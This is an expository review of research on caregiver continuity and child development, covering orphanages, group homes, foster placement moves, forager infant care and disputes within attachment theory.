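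The effect on social life is oddly small, given that these children have their greatest deficits in social and emotional behaviour, according to *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development*. Differences in measurement probably explain much of the disagreement. Most of the pooled studies used standard questionnaires about moods and conduct, which do not cover whether a child would leave the park with a stranger. Some also tested children years after they had left the institution. van IJzendoorn and colleagues add that children may learn in an institution to hide their feelings, so that a caregiver filling in a form sees no problem.

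The differences were much larger when researchers observed attachment directly. In 11 studies with 471 children, 24 percent were securely attached to their closest caregiver in the institution, compared with a norm of 62 percent in ordinary families. About 57 percent were disorganized or unclassifiable, compared with a norm of 15 percent. The more recent pool of 20,720 infants and parents has fewer secure infants and more disorganized ones than these norms. Using it as the comparison would shrink both gaps by about a quarter, but they would still be large.

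Social recovery is also better than the review's finding of almost none suggests, because the review measured change only from the first assessment after children left the institution and so missed any improvement in the first weeks or months. Among children adopted from Romania into British families, 60 percent were securely attached at about age four, as measured by a version of the Strange Situation.

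These averages don't show how much of the harm came from changing staff, because too few studies had recorded staffing well enough for the reviewers to pool them. One institution had a caregiver for every six children by day, a better ratio than most, yet children spent only 6 percent of their waking time interacting with a caregiver, or about 40 minutes of a 12-hour day. Keeping the same caregivers would have done little for those children unless the caregivers had also behaved differently. Age at leaving is another confounder, because children who leave late have usually had both more caregivers and more exposure to the institution's other problems.

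Selection bias is a smaller problem than it might seem, because a randomized trial found effects of leaving an institution similar to those in the pooled studies. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project assigned 68 of 136 institutionalized children to foster families it had recruited and paid, and the other 68 to usual care. About half of the fostered children became securely attached, a much higher share than among those who had stayed in institutional care, but lower than among Romanian children living with their own parents. Many children in the comparison group later moved to families too, so the true effect is probably larger. The trial is strong evidence that family care helps, but not that lasting caregivers are the reason.

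### Losing a caregiver and never having one

Michael Rutter, the British child psychiatrist who wrote *Maternal Deprivation Reassessed*, thought the phrase "maternal deprivation" covered several different kinds of harm. A child who loses someone he loves is distressed, but unlike a child who never had the chance to form such a tie, he has learned how to love someone. Rutter believed that failing to form a bond in the early years did more lasting damage to a child's relationships than breaking one, and that quarrelling at home contributed more to delinquency than separation itself.

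If this is right, turnover harms infants mainly when no caregiver stays long enough to become special to them. Bowlby thought that the effects of separations added up, so he would expect each of the 50 departures in a London nursery to do further harm. The two views differ on a child who has one lasting caregiver and many temporary ones. Bowlby would expect the temporary caregivers' departures to harm the child, while Rutter would expect the child to be mostly all right.

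The evidence tends to support Rutter. Children with a preferred caregiver were less indiscriminate than others in the same institution, though they presumably saw about as many staff come and go. Most of the adopted children in Tizard's London study formed good ties to their new parents after dozens of nurses had left. But many of those nurses had never meant much to the children, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when a child repeatedly loses people he has become attached to.

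Rutter later led the English and Romanian Adoptees study, from which several of the findings above come. It followed children who entered Romania's worst orphanages within weeks of birth and were later adopted by British families, and compared them with children adopted within Britain who had not suffered deprivation. More than 20 years later, those who had spent over six months in the orphanages still had higher rates of autistic features, attention problems and disinhibited behaviour towards strangers. In 2004 Rutter, O'Connor and their colleagues argued that early deprivation had probably altered the children's brain development, since the problems lasted through years in good homes. They also stressed that these problems were not inevitable, because many children with the same history did well.

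Hunger could also have explained the harm. Rutter's group used the children's weight on leaving to separate the effects of hunger from those of social deprivation, and found that both did harm. Undernourished infants had very small heads at age six even if they had left within six months, whereas well-nourished infants who left that early did not. The St Petersburg children grew better on the same food once they had steadier and warmer caregivers, which suggests that care can affect the body directly.

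Even apart from hunger, children in the Romanian orphanages lacked conversation, play and hygiene as well as lasting caregivers, so the adoptees' severe problems cannot be attributed to staff turnover alone. The London nurseries also lacked lasting caregivers but provided most of the rest. Their children did not develop the Romanian adoptees' wide range of problems, but many were still too friendly with strangers. This is the best reason to think that overfriendliness comes from lacking a lasting caregiver.

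## Group homes and repeated moves in later childhood

Most research on orphanages concerns babies, but most orphans are older. In low- and middle-income countries, 95 percent of them are over five (Whetten, Ostermann and colleagues, 2014, *Three-Year Change in the Wellbeing of Orphaned and Separated Children*). A child who enters a group home at nine has usually had years with a parent or grandparent. If Rutter was right that never forming a bond does more damage than losing one, group care should harm this child less than it harms an infant. But she may find nobody to replace the adults she has lost, and if the authorities keep moving her, she may lose anyone she does find.

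### Shifts, key workers and house parents

A modern group home is usually an ordinary house where a handful of children or teenagers live, looked after by paid staff working shifts. A week has 168 hours, so keeping two adults on duty at all times takes eight or nine people working 40 hours each. Many homes assign each child one of these workers as a key worker, who follows the child's schooling, deals with the family and is the person the child is supposed to turn to. Even the key worker is there for less than a quarter of the week, and the child is asleep or at school for part of that time.

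House-parent homes also raise children in groups, but mostly without shift staff. In the traditional model of SOS Children's Villages, an international charity, a house mother lives with several children, often including siblings, in one of a cluster of family houses. Assistants relieve her, but she is normally there at breakfast and bedtime, for years if she stays in the job. A shift home and a house-parent home with the same number of children can differ greatly in continuity of care, so a study that groups both as "institutions" may obscure the difference.

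Eight people also have to agree on bedtimes, phones and pocket money, and a written rulebook is the easiest way to do so. Dozier, Kaufman and colleagues (2014) describe a drawback of such rules in *Consensus Statement on Group Care for Children and Adolescents*. Parents can relax a rule when a teenager shows he can manage without it, because they know him. Teenagers generally accept that adults may forbid hitting, stealing and drugs, but they regard their friends, privacy and hobbies as their own business. Institutions with standard rules often regulate these too, and this may provoke defiance. Staff may also learn less about the residents, because parents know where their teenagers go mainly from what the teenagers tell them, and teenagers tell adults they trust.

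Agreement between caregivers is therefore less clearly good at age 15 than at age two, at least when staff reach it by treating every child alike. Staff who have worked together for years could agree on how to treat each child individually, but a new staff member has little except the rulebook to guide them.

### Orphans in five countries

The best evidence that group care need not harm older children comes from the Positive Outcomes for Orphans study. Between 2006 and 2008, Whetten's team enrolled 1,357 children from 83 institutions and 1,480 from families in Cambodia, Ethiopia, India, Kenya and Tanzania. All were between 6 and 12 and had either lost at least one parent or been separated from both with no prospect of their return. In each of six areas, the researchers listed every institution and chose up to 20 at random, then found the children living with families in randomly chosen neighbourhoods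 nearby. Random selection matters because a researcher who visits orphanages by invitation will mostly see good ones.

An institution was any home where at least five children from two or more families lived with unrelated caregivers. Some were small houses with live-in caregivers, and others were large facilities whose staff worked in shifts and were not assigned to particular children.

Caregivers rated each child's health and emotional difficulties, and older children also rated their own difficulties. Interviewers measured the children and tested their problem-solving and memory. The table shows the average for children in institutions minus the average for children in families, including only children the researchers could still find three years later.

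| Measure | At the start | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Health, rated by caregiver (1 to 5) | +0.38 | +0.07 |
| Height for age (standard deviations) | −0.09 | +0.14 |
| Problem-solving (0 to 19) | +0.19 | +0.10 |
| Memory (0 to 15) | +0.45 | +0.11 |
| Ill in the past two weeks | −21 points | +1 point |
| Emotional difficulties, rated by caregiver (0 to 40) | −0.60 | +0.55 |
| Emotional difficulties, rated by child (0 to 40) | +0.03 | +0.31 |

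At the end of the study, children in institutions were slightly taller and healthier, while caregivers reported slightly fewer emotional difficulties in children who lived with families, a gap of about a tenth of a standard deviation. The other differences could be due to chance. Whether a child lived in an institution or with a family accounted for less than 3 percent of the variation in any measure at that point. Differences between individual institutions or neighbourhoods accounted for 8 to 14 percent.

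Whetten and colleagues conclude that group homes do not universally harm children, and their figures support this. But as critics of institutions would expect, children in institutions were rated as having fewer emotional difficulties than children in families at the start and more at the end, a relative change of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The children in institutions may have been slowly falling behind, or those in families may have been recovering from a recent death. The children's self-ratings show no reliable relative change, although only 554 children were old enough to give them at both points.

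Caregivers' ratings may also mean different things in the two settings. At the start, 193 staff rated all the children in institutions, about seven each, while each child in a family had their own caregiver to rate them. Someone looking after seven children may not notice that one of them is quietly unhappy. The researchers did not measure attachment to caregivers, so a child could do well on every measure in the table and still have nobody to go to when frightened.

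The researchers also could not control who entered an institution. More than half of the children in families still lived with a biological parent, which should have favoured the families. *A Comparison of the Wellbeing of Orphans and Abandoned Children* (2009), an earlier report on the same children, also compared the children in institutions with only those children in families who had lost both parents or been abandoned by them. The children in institutions still did no worse. However, 27 percent of the children in institutions dropped out of the study over the three years, against 13 percent of those in families. The dropouts were much like the other children at the start, but nobody knows how they fared afterwards, and some may have left because they were unhappy.

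Poverty distorts this comparison in the opposite direction from the Romanian one. In Romania, children often went hungry in the orphanages, whereas a Kenyan study that Whetten's team cites found that children in group homes were more likely than those in families to have their basic material needs met. Regular meals and medicine may have offset some harm from how the homes organised care. A government can therefore use the Whetten study to predict what would happen if it sent orphans to the families they actually have, but the study does not isolate the effect of living with paid staff.

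### The case against living in groups

Dozier's statement appeared in the same year and is much stricter about group care. Its ten signatories include several researchers from the studies of kibbutz infants and Romanian orphanages, among them Abraham Sagi-Schwartz, Marinus van IJzendoorn and Charles Zeanah. They hold that a child of any age needs a lasting relationship with at least one committed adult, and that no group setting, however small, should serve as a place to live. They would allow group care only for treatment that a child cannot get in a less restrictive setting, and only for as long as the treatment lasts.

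Much of the disagreement comes from what group homes are compared with. Dozier and colleagues compared them with a stable, well-supported family, while Whetten's team compared them with whatever family an orphan had, usually a surviving parent. A group home could easily be worse than a good foster family but no worse than an overstretched widow or aunt. Whetten's team does not recommend institutions either. It points out that children in Bucharest who went to ordinary government foster homes improved less than those placed with the trial's trained and supervised foster parents.

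The statement's evidence on teenagers is weaker than its evidence on infants. To show that group care can harm children with no history of trauma, it relies on the kibbutz, where the harm was mainly to infants' attachment to their mothers and was mostly no longer apparent by adulthood. For older children, it cites a study by Ryan and colleagues, who matched young people in group homes with others in foster care on race, sex, abuse, earlier placements, behaviour problems and running away. Those in group homes were 2.4 times as likely to be arrested. However, the study matched them on whether they had behaviour problems, not on how severe the problems were. Group-home staff may also call the police about a fight that foster parents would settle themselves.

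The findings on safety are harder to dismiss. In Dutch research, young people in residential care reported physical abuse almost twice as often as those in foster care and three times as often as the general population of their age. Sexual abuse was also more common in residential care, but no more common in foster care than in the general population. Some of the gap in violence must come from housing many aggressive teenagers together, but group homes do this by design.

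### Residential and foster care compared

In rich countries, the usual alternative to a group home is a foster family. Li, Chng and Chu, in *Comparing Long-Term Placement Outcomes of Residential and Family Foster Care*, pooled 23 studies of 13,630 children and found that those in foster families had fewer emotional and behavioural problems than those in residential care and viewed their care more positively. But social workers often choose residential care because a child is already violent or has been through several foster families, so part of the gap may have existed before the placement.

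Strijbosch, Stams and colleagues (2015) reviewed 19 studies, all controlled, and found that children in other kinds of care did better than those in institutions by a third of a standard deviation. According to the evidence summary *Residential care*, most of this advantage disappeared when both groups received evidence-based treatments. This suggests that differences in treatment caused some of the apparent effect of the setting.

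Gutterswijk, Kuiper and colleagues (2020), in *The outcome of non-residential youth care compared to residential youth care*, object that Strijbosch's analysis made no allowance for how the children differed at the outset. They tried to correct this in a pool of 24 studies with 16,943 participants, through matching, random assignment and adjustment for earlier scores. Residential care still did worse, by 0.21 standard deviations, but the result depended heavily on the alternative:

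- **Treatment foster care** had an advantage of 0.36. A young person picked at random from it would do better than one picked from residential care about 60 times in 100.
- **Treatment at home** had an advantage of 0.08, or about 52 times in 100, which is close to none.

Treatment foster care had better results than treatment at home, even though the young people treated at home stayed with their own parents. Those in foster care lived with trained foster parents for only six to nine months, while a clinical team worked with them and their families. This suggests that keeping the same caregivers was not what mattered most, and that attentive, skilled adults can help a teenager within months, even if everyone knows he will leave. It doesn't show that continuity is worthless, since many of the parents had been part of the problem. Treatment foster care also separates the teenager from other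 troubled teenagers, which could account for some of the benefit.

In the British Journal of Social Work, Eriksson and colleagues report that the evidence on the short-term effects of residential care is highly limited and depends on two meta-analyses of studies that are more than a decade old.

### What a change of placement does

Foster children often change families, and those who move most have the most problems. Moving may cause the problems, or foster parents may give up on difficult children. Rubin, O'Reilly and colleagues (2007) tried to separate these explanations in *The Impact of Placement Stability on Behavioral Well-being for Children in Foster Care*, a study of 729 American children whom the authorities had removed from home after a report of maltreatment. The children were 15 or younger and stayed in care for at least 18 months. The researchers left out the few who had spent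 long periods in group homes.

Fifty-two percent of the children settled into a lasting placement within 45 days, 19 percent settled later and 28 percent never did. At 18 months, 31 percent of the children who settled early had behaviour problems, compared with 51 percent of those who never settled. Children over two counted as having behaviour problems if their caregiver's answers to a standard checklist put them in roughly the worst-behaved sixth of their age group. For infants, the researchers used questions about crying and fussing.

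To make this adjustment, the researchers estimated how likely each child was to end up without a stable home, a figure called a propensity score. They based it on the child's age, behaviour and health at entry, earlier contact with child protection, and parents' problems. They then sorted the children into bands of low, medium and high risk, and compared those who settled with those who did not while holding the risk band constant. A calm toddler who kept moving was thus compared mainly with other calm toddlers rather than with angry 13-year-olds.

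| Estimated chance of behaviour problems at 18 months | Settled within 45 days | Never settled |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk children | 22% | 36% |
| High-risk children | 47% | 64% |

Children who never settled had twice the odds of behaviour problems (odds ratio 1.99, 95 percent confidence interval 1.13 to 3.50). Without adjustment for the children's measured backgrounds, the ratio would have been about 2.3, so those backgrounds explain only a small part of the link. The ratio is the same in both rows of the table because the statistical model assumed it would be, so the table is not separate evidence that moves hurt easy children as much as difficult ones.

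The larger weakness is that the study adjusts only for what was measured at entry. A boy who is calm at the first interview may start hitting his foster sister in the third month, and the family may send him away because of it. The study would then count his behaviour as a result of the move. Some evidence suggests that this happens. According to ASEBA's *National Survey of Child and Adolescent Well-Being*, Aarons and colleagues followed 500 children from the same national survey and measured both moves and behaviour at several points. They found links in both directions, but more evidence that problems led to moves than that moves led to problems.

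Many moves have nothing to do with the child, which supports Rubin's interpretation. In one county in the survey, 70 percent were administrative, for example because a case passed to a different agency or a court ruled on where the child should live. Comparing children who had only administrative moves with children who had none would come close to a natural experiment, but Rubin and colleagues did not separate these moves from the rest. They also relied on whoever was looking after the child at 18 months, and in the unsettled group this person had often known the child only briefly.

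Maguire, May and colleagues (2024) found the same uncertainty in *A Systematic Review of the Impact of Placement Instability*, which covered 14 studies, 12 of them American. Moves predicted aggression and rule-breaking fairly consistently, and anxiety and low mood less consistently. One study found no link with behaviour. In an Australian study, children who kept moving improved in most respects over eight months, as did those who stayed put. The studies also counted moves differently. One compared children with five or more moves in a year with everyone else, so its stable group could include a child who had moved four times.

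More recent papers tend to make this point more firmly. *Developmental outcomes across foster care, adoption, and child welfare services* (2026) links each additional move to weaker attachment, disrupted schooling and a higher risk of mental health problems. But it also notes that older children and those with behavioural difficulties move most often, which makes the link hard to interpret. Moves probably do some harm of their own, but an odds ratio of two is better read as an upper estimate of the effect than as its likely size.

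### Attachment to staff, and what happens when they leave

Dozier's group argues that shift work itself impedes attachment, because a child can become attached only to an adult who is consistently available over a long period. This seems too strict, since about half of the infants cared for by kibbutz metaplot were securely attached to them, even though the metaplot went home every evening. A key worker who is there five days a week for several years could presumably become important to a teenager too. High staff turnover is a more serious obstacle, as are the rules some homes adopt to avoid legal liability, which forbid activities that might bring staff and residents closer. Like the London nurseries, these homes combine changing caregivers with a policy of discouraging closeness.

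Being older does not seem to prevent children from forming secure attachments to new carers. Joseph and colleagues, whose work the statement cites, studied maltreated adolescents who had joined their foster families in middle childhood or later. Many had not been secure with their birth parents, yet some formed secure attachments to their foster carers, and this was more likely when the two got on well in observed interactions. The secure adolescents also behaved better, though their good behaviour may have made it easier to form the attachment.

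Porter, Mitchell and Giraldi (2020) reviewed 111 papers for SOS Children's Villages in *Function, quality and outcomes of residential care*. They list stable, trusting relationships with staff as a feature of good residential care, and add that caregivers need to be emotionally available, which requires training, supervision and few children per adult. However, few of the papers focused on what makes care good, and the reviewers could not tell whether residents' disadvantages came from their care or from what had happened to them before it.

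A key worker's resignation disrupts a teenager's life less than a change of foster family. The teenager loses one adult but keeps his room, school and friends, whereas a foster child who moves may lose all of them at once. This difference may matter, because in a study that Maguire's team reviewed, changes of home predicted anxiety and depression in 16- to 18-year-olds only when the researchers also counted changes of school. Figures for placement moves therefore probably overstate the effect of losing a member of staff, unless she was the only person the teenager trusted.

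When staff come and go, residents may rely on one another, as kibbutz children did. But unlike a kibbutz age group, the residents of a group home arrive and leave at different times, and many have serious behaviour problems. Alink and colleagues, who studied abuse in Dutch residential care, suspect that unstable staffing and unstable groups both contribute to the violence there, because neither staff nor friends stay long enough to protect anyone. The violence may also drive staff away, since 81 percent of the group workers in a related study had experienced it.

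## Forager infants held by many people

Foragers live mainly by hunting, fishing and gathering. In a forager camp, eight or more people may look after a baby in a single day. They are the baby's mother, siblings, other relatives and neighbours, rather than staff on a roster. Forager infants therefore combine two conditions that nurseries and group homes do not: they have many caregivers at once, and their mother is still one of them.

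Anthropologists study these groups partly because humans lived by foraging for most of their history. But today's foragers are modern peoples with their own histories. The Agta of the Philippines, for example, trade with farmers and sometimes work for wages. The way foragers treat their babies today is therefore at best indirect evidence of how people treated theirs in the distant past.

### Who holds the baby

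Researchers usually follow one child through the daylight hours and note who holds, feeds, carries or watches it. Most count everyone except the mother as a helper, including the father. Kramer and Veile (2018) compiled figures for several peoples in *Infant allocare in traditional societies*. The table combines some of these figures with results from *Sensitive responsiveness and multiple caregiving networks among Mbendjele BaYaka hunter-gatherers* (Chaudhary, Salali and Swanepoel, 2023), a study from the rainforest of the Republic of Congo.

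| People | Children observed | Share from people other than the mother |
|---|---|---|
| Efe (Congo Basin) | Infants at 18 weeks | 60% of care |
| Aka (Central Africa) | 6 infants aged 1 to 4 months | About half of holding |
| Mbendjele BaYaka (Republic of Congo) | 18 children under 4 | 40–50% of care |
| Savanna Pumé (Venezuela) | 11 nursing children under 3 | 49% of hands-on care |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | Children under 4 | 31% of holding |
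| !Kung (Kalahari) | Infants up to 20 months | 20–25% of physical contact |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the researchers measured different things in children of different ages. Age alone can change the result a good deal. Among the Hadza, the time infants spent interacting with people other than their mothers rose from 22 percent in the first year to 56 percent in the second. The Efe figure is still striking, because mothers provided only about 40 percent of the care at four months, when babies still depend on their mothers' milk.

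The Aka figure comes from just six infants, observed from six in the morning to six in the evening but only in camp. Mothers held them for 51 percent of that time, fathers for 22 percent and others for 28 percent. Aka fathers do more hands-on care than fathers in any other society on record. Mbendjele fathers, who belong to a neighbouring branch of the same people, provided less than a tenth of the care that came from helpers. When Aka mothers are working, they hold their babies less, and helpers make up the difference.

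### How quickly someone comes

Chaudhary, Salali and Swanepoel followed 18 BaYaka children in three camps, each for 12 daylight hours. According to Simply Psychology's summary of the study, someone responded to 99 percent of crying bouts, usually within 25 seconds and nearly always by comforting or feeding the child. The observers never saw anyone scold a child for crying. Infants under 18 months were in physical contact with someone for 9.2 of the 12 hours and alone for about 15 minutes.

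According to an article in the anthropology magazine Sapiens, mothers dealt with just under half of the crying bouts alone. Helpers settled more than 40 percent on their own, often by drumming on the child's back or yodelling gently, and mothers and helpers handled the rest together.

!Kung mothers handle more of the crying themselves. Kruger and Konner (2010), in *Who Responds to Crying?*, found that other people managed a third of crying bouts without the mother. But mothers responded to every bout that lasted 30 seconds or more, joined by someone else in half of those cases, so the bouts others handled alone all lasted under 30 seconds. Perhaps helpers deal with small upsets and leave serious ones to the mother, or perhaps these bouts were short because a helper soothed the infant quickly.

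BaYaka infants had many caregivers and still got quick responses, unlike infants during communal nights on the kibbutz or in the baby homes of St Petersburg. The BaYaka also agreed on what to do about crying, since whoever came did much the same thing. We know less about whether they agreed on other matters, such as what a three-year-old may take from someone else's plate.

The number of caregivers depends on what counts as care. Archaeology (2023), citing a statement from the University of Cambridge, reports about 15 per infant, and more than 20 for some children. Counting only people who touched or tended the child, the average is seven or eight besides the mother. The most involved of these helpers typically gave over half of all helpers' hands-on care, the second about a quarter, and the top four together over 90 percent.

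In hours, these proportions look quite different from a roster of eight. An infant under 18 months received about 8.8 hours of close care in the 12 hours. If helpers provided 45 percent of it, the mother gave nearly five hours, the first helper at least two and the second about one. All the helpers after the fourth gave less than 25 minutes between them. An infant typically had one helper who looked after nobody else's child during the day, which no infant in the Bucharest institutions could have had.

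It is much less certain whether the same people were still looking after the child a year later. Observers who followed a child for one day in a well-run nursery might also see three or four devoted caregivers, and only a longer study would show that those caregivers leave. Parents and siblings presumably stay with a BaYaka child, but families often move between camps and most people in a camp are not close relatives, so a child's favourite neighbour may live elsewhere by the following year. Most likely, the child has a lasting core of family caregivers and a changing group of others, but single days of observation cannot confirm this.

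### Children looking after children

Chaudhary, Page and colleagues (2024), in *Hunter–Gatherer children's close-proximity networks*, mapped who was near 30 Agta and 19 BaYaka children under four, in six Agta and three BaYaka camps. Everyone in each camp wore a small radio device on a belt or wristband for five to nine days. Every two minutes, each device sent out a signal that any other device within three metres recorded.

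Mothers made up 22 percent of the Agta children's close company and 21 percent of the BaYaka children's. These figures can't be compared directly with the half or more of hands-on care that BaYaka mothers gave, because they measure who was near the child, not who was caring for it. If a mother is nursing her baby while three children play beside her, the devices record four people near the baby, and she counts for a quarter of its company.

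Siblings and unrelated neighbours each accounted for about 30 percent of the time children spent near people other than their mothers. The average unrelated neighbour accounted for less than 2 percent of the total, but two or three usually spent much more time near a given child. The top three together accounted for about 20 percent.

People under 17 accounted for 54 percent of the helpers' share in both populations. Among other foragers with available figures, their portion ranges from 54 to 62 percent. Fathers' portion is always below 20 percent, and grandmothers' ranges from 2 percent among the Agta to 21 percent elsewhere. Agta women have babies until later in life than BaYaka women, so an Agta grandmother more often has a young child of her own to look after.

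BaYaka boys and girls start caring for younger children at about four, and girls do more of it as they get older. From the age of two, toddlers spend much of the day in mixed-age playgroups with no adults. Chaudhary and colleagues point out that the older children are mostly there to play, but they also do the supervising. Nursing mothers gathered food more efficiently on trips where girls aged four to seven minded their babies.

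Kibbutz toddlers also had a steady group of companions, but they were all about the same age, so an adult had to feed and comfort them. In a forager playgroup, an eight-year-old can do some of this. It is less clear how well she does it, because the devices can detect that a child is within three metres of a toddler but not whether she is holding, watching or ignoring him. A detailed video study of a four-year-old BaYaka boy suggested that even children that young can respond sensitively to an infant, but a single case is limited evidence.

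### Are humans cooperative breeders?

Sarah Hrdy and others have used cooperative breeding to explain human sociability, arguing that infants had to win over their helpers. In the loose sense, the term means that others help parents raise their young, as humans plainly do. The stricter and more common definition requires the helpers to be sexually mature adults who are not breeding themselves. Fewer than 5 percent of mammals and about 10 percent of birds meet this definition. In communal breeding, several mothers or couples with young of their own share the work.

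Foragers do not fit either definition well. Chaudhary and colleagues found that 69 percent of the helpers' share came from people who were not having children at the time, as in cooperative breeding. But most of these helpers were themselves children. The strict definition is about adults of reproductive age who are not reproducing, and they contributed only 6 percent among the Agta and 4 percent among the BaYaka. In Ivey's earlier study of the Efe, women who were not reproducing made up nearly a third of women of reproductive age but gave only 12 percent of the help.

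Unrelated parents who mind each other's children resemble communal breeders. In *Testing adaptive hypotheses of alloparenting in Agta foragers*, Page, Thomas and colleagues (2019) examined why they do it, using a week of proximity data on 85 children and 147 helpers. Helpers spent more time near related children and near children whose household had helped theirs. When the researchers excluded helpers from the child's own household, who were mostly siblings, kinship predicted very little of the time helpers spent near children, while reciprocity predicted as much as before.

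The same study found that close relatives gave more help to households with many children and few adults, but unrelated people did not. Page and colleagues suggest that unrelated people may avoid such families because the families cannot help them in return. If so, a child's wider circle of caregivers depends partly on how well its parents reciprocate, and the children who most need outside help may be the least likely to get it.

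Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that either label hides what is unusual about forager care. Their case is strong for hands-on care, but they didn't measure who brings in the food. Fathers and grandmothers probably contribute more to providing food than to care within three metres of a baby.

### What is known about the children

Chaudhary, Salali and Swanepoel recorded the care in much more detail than its effects, and did not assess the children's attachments or psychological health. They suggest that Western infants may take slow responses as a sign of neglect or danger, which could make more of them insecure. This is possible, but comparing the two groups would require the share of BaYaka infants who are secure, which the study does not report.

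The evidence on survival is mixed. Page and colleagues consider it well established that in most settings some relative improves a child's survival or wellbeing or the mother's fertility, though which relative varies. Hadza children, for instance, tend to be healthier when their grandmothers put more effort into gathering food, but this may be because of the children's diet rather than who holds them.

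Kramer and Veile studied hands-on help among the Pumé and in two samples of Maya farmers in Mexico taken about 20 years apart. They found no detectable link between the amount of help and infants' weight, the gap between births or the number of surviving children. Their samples were small, so they could have missed a moderate benefit. People may also help most when a baby is sickly, which would hide any benefit.

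Mothers did benefit immediately. For every 10 percent increase in help, a mother was about 25 percent less likely to be tending the baby at a given moment, which could save her an estimated 165 kilocalories a day. The siblings who helped lost little, since they did not play, work or study less.

Chaudhary and colleagues mention an experimental game in which older Agta children willingly gave food to younger ones. Agta adults also share food widely, so the children could have learned to share by watching them, regardless of who held them as infants. The evidence for claims about trust is even weaker. Some anthropologists believe that care by many people teaches a child to rely on the group as a whole rather than on any one person, but they infer this largely from how people treat the child.

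Popular accounts often go further. UC Davis' *Why parents might wish they had alloparents on their team* relays an NPR report that parents are probably not psychologically adapted to raising children in isolation. The BaYaka findings make it plausible that mothers in the past had a great deal of help, but they do not show that infants need eight caregivers to develop normally. Natural selection may have favoured shared care because it left mothers free to gather food, even if it had little effect on children's emotional development.

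### The dispute over attachment theory

Bowlby and Ainsworth worked mainly with Western mothers, and several anthropologists and psychologists believe that this distorted the whole theory. Morelli, Nandita Chaudhary and colleagues (2017), in *Taking Culture Seriously*, whose group includes the psychologist Heidi Keller, set out the case in detail. Attachment researchers hold that a sensitive caregiver waits for the child's signals, follows the child's lead, praises him and encourages him to show his feelings. According to Morelli and colleagues, this describes well-educated city families of European descent, who want their children to know their own minds and act on them. Much of the world brings up children differently:

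- **Caregivers direct the child.** In a study of 12 communities by Whiting and Edwards, mothers everywhere except the United States ranked first or second in training and controlling their children.
- **They act before the child asks.** Efe caregivers, among others, often meet an infant's needs around the time the infant first shows them or even earlier. Constant physical contact makes this easier.
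- **They calm feelings rather than encourage them.** Gusii farmers in Kenya quickly soothe an unhappy baby but take little notice when it babbles.

The critics stress that these caregivers are often warm, and that children experience them as warm, but that the caregivers have different aims. A Beng mother in Côte d'Ivoire paints her baby and puts jewellery on it twice a day so that more people will want to look after it, and some Beng mothers look away from their infants so they don't become too attached. Morelli and colleagues argue that such children learn to depend on a group. *Attachment Theory*, an article on Indigenous children in the child protection system, describes this as a secure base in a system of caregivers. The article treats the usual theory as a barrier for these children because an official looking for one mother-like figure could misjudge a family where several people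 share that role.

Defenders of the theory reply that even monotropy never meant attachment to a single figure. Bakermans-Kranenburg (2021) notes in *The limits of the attachment network* that Bowlby called that idea "nonsense" in his letters. In 1958 Bowlby used the term for an infant's tendency to direct its responses toward particular people, or a particular group, rather than toward just anyone. *Attachment Goes to Court*, attachment researchers' position statement on custody disputes, warns against choosing one "psychological parent" after a divorce, which is close to what the critics want.

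Morelli and colleagues accept that children become attached to people in distinctive relationships. The remaining dispute is narrower than the rhetoric suggests. It concerns whether Ainsworth's kind of sensitivity is what makes children secure everywhere, and whether security rests on separate ties to individuals or on the group.

The BaYaka findings bear on both questions but settle neither. They show that prompt comfort is not unique to the West, but the critics already say that caregivers in many communities respond quickly to distress. The critics doubt that caregivers everywhere respond to babbling and smiles or let the child take the lead, and data on crying can't test that. Care is also concentrated among a few helpers, which is consistent with the defenders' view, and Chaudhary, Salali and Swanepoel speculate that BaYaka children may form about as many attachments as Western ones.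 But an infant cannot choose who picks it up, so the amount of care each helper gives doesn't show whom the infant prefers. A better test would be whom a frightened toddler runs to when the mother and several helpers are all within reach, and whether another member of the group can comfort the child just as well when that person is away.

Older children can say whom they turn to. *Comparing Attachment Networks During Middle Childhood in Two Contrasting Cultural Contexts* reports interviews with children from the Nseh community in Cameroon and from Bad Nauheim, a town in Germany. Children in both places named several people, and the Cameroonian children named more. This fits the view that shared care widens a child's network without making the people in it interchangeable, though the children's answers may not reflect the attachments they had as infants.

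### Is there a maximum number of attachments?

Bakermans-Kranenburg asks how many people a child can become attached to, securely or not, which depends on what counts as attachment. In Ainsworth's definition, the child seeks comfort from a particular person and has a lasting, emotionally important bond with them. The child wants to be near that person and is upset by an unwanted separation. By this definition, a child who runs to a pool attendant for comfort after other children push him under the water is not attached to the attendant.

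Her best evidence on numbers comes from Glasgow in the early 1960s, where Schaffer and Emerson followed 60 infants from working-class families. Many of the mothers spent their afternoons at the grandmother's flat, where other relatives helped with the baby. The researchers regularly asked the mothers whose departure made the infant protest, for example when someone put it down or left it in its pram outside a shop. When the infants first began to protest, usually at around six months old, 71 percent did so only when their mother left, and the other 29 percent did so over more than one person. Six months later, 78 percent protested over more than one person and 28 percent over five or more.

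Bakermans-Kranenburg points out that protest shows a bond but not necessarily an attachment, so these figures may be too high. She takes the increase with age to mean that a child needs a separate mental picture of each caregiver, including what to expect from them, and that young infants can manage only a few. The Glasgow infants could also have formed more bonds as they got older simply because they had spent more time with each person. Because that time increases with age, the study cannot separate the two explanations.

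Children take time to form new ties. In one study, most foster children showed patterns of attachment behaviour within two months, according to their foster parents' diaries. In another, which observed children adopted from institutions, only a third clearly distinguished the new parent from other adults after one to three months, but 90 percent did after seven to nine. Children who had been through more changes of care took longer.

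She infers that there is a maximum number of caregivers a child can deal with, because children did badly in institutions where they had many. Besides Tizard's nurseries in London, she cites a home in Ukraine where children had more than 50 caregivers before their fourth birthday, and one in Greece where they had an average of 29 in six months. But this evidence does not show that there is a maximum, because turnover in such places was also high and the children often got little attention from anyone.

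Bakermans-Kranenburg suggests that a child's attachments may be limited by how much opportunity the child has to learn how each caregiver responds, rather than by the number of caregivers. Her remarks on small group homes such as SOS villages are consistent with this. The few studies of these homes have mixed results and find children hardly better off than in conventional institutions, which would be odd if having fewer caregivers were enough.

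The only specific figures Bakermans-Kranenburg offers come from Smith, who estimated in 1980 that in most cultures no more than about ten people have much to do with a given child, and that sharing care among up to five should not interfere with attachment. She knows of no systematic research on the question since then. The BaYaka fit Smith's estimate well, with seven or eight helpers but only about four who do much. Each helper beyond the fourth gives the infant only a few minutes of close care a day, so lack of time together may limit how many helpers the infant gets to know long before memory does.

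## Shared care of the young in other species

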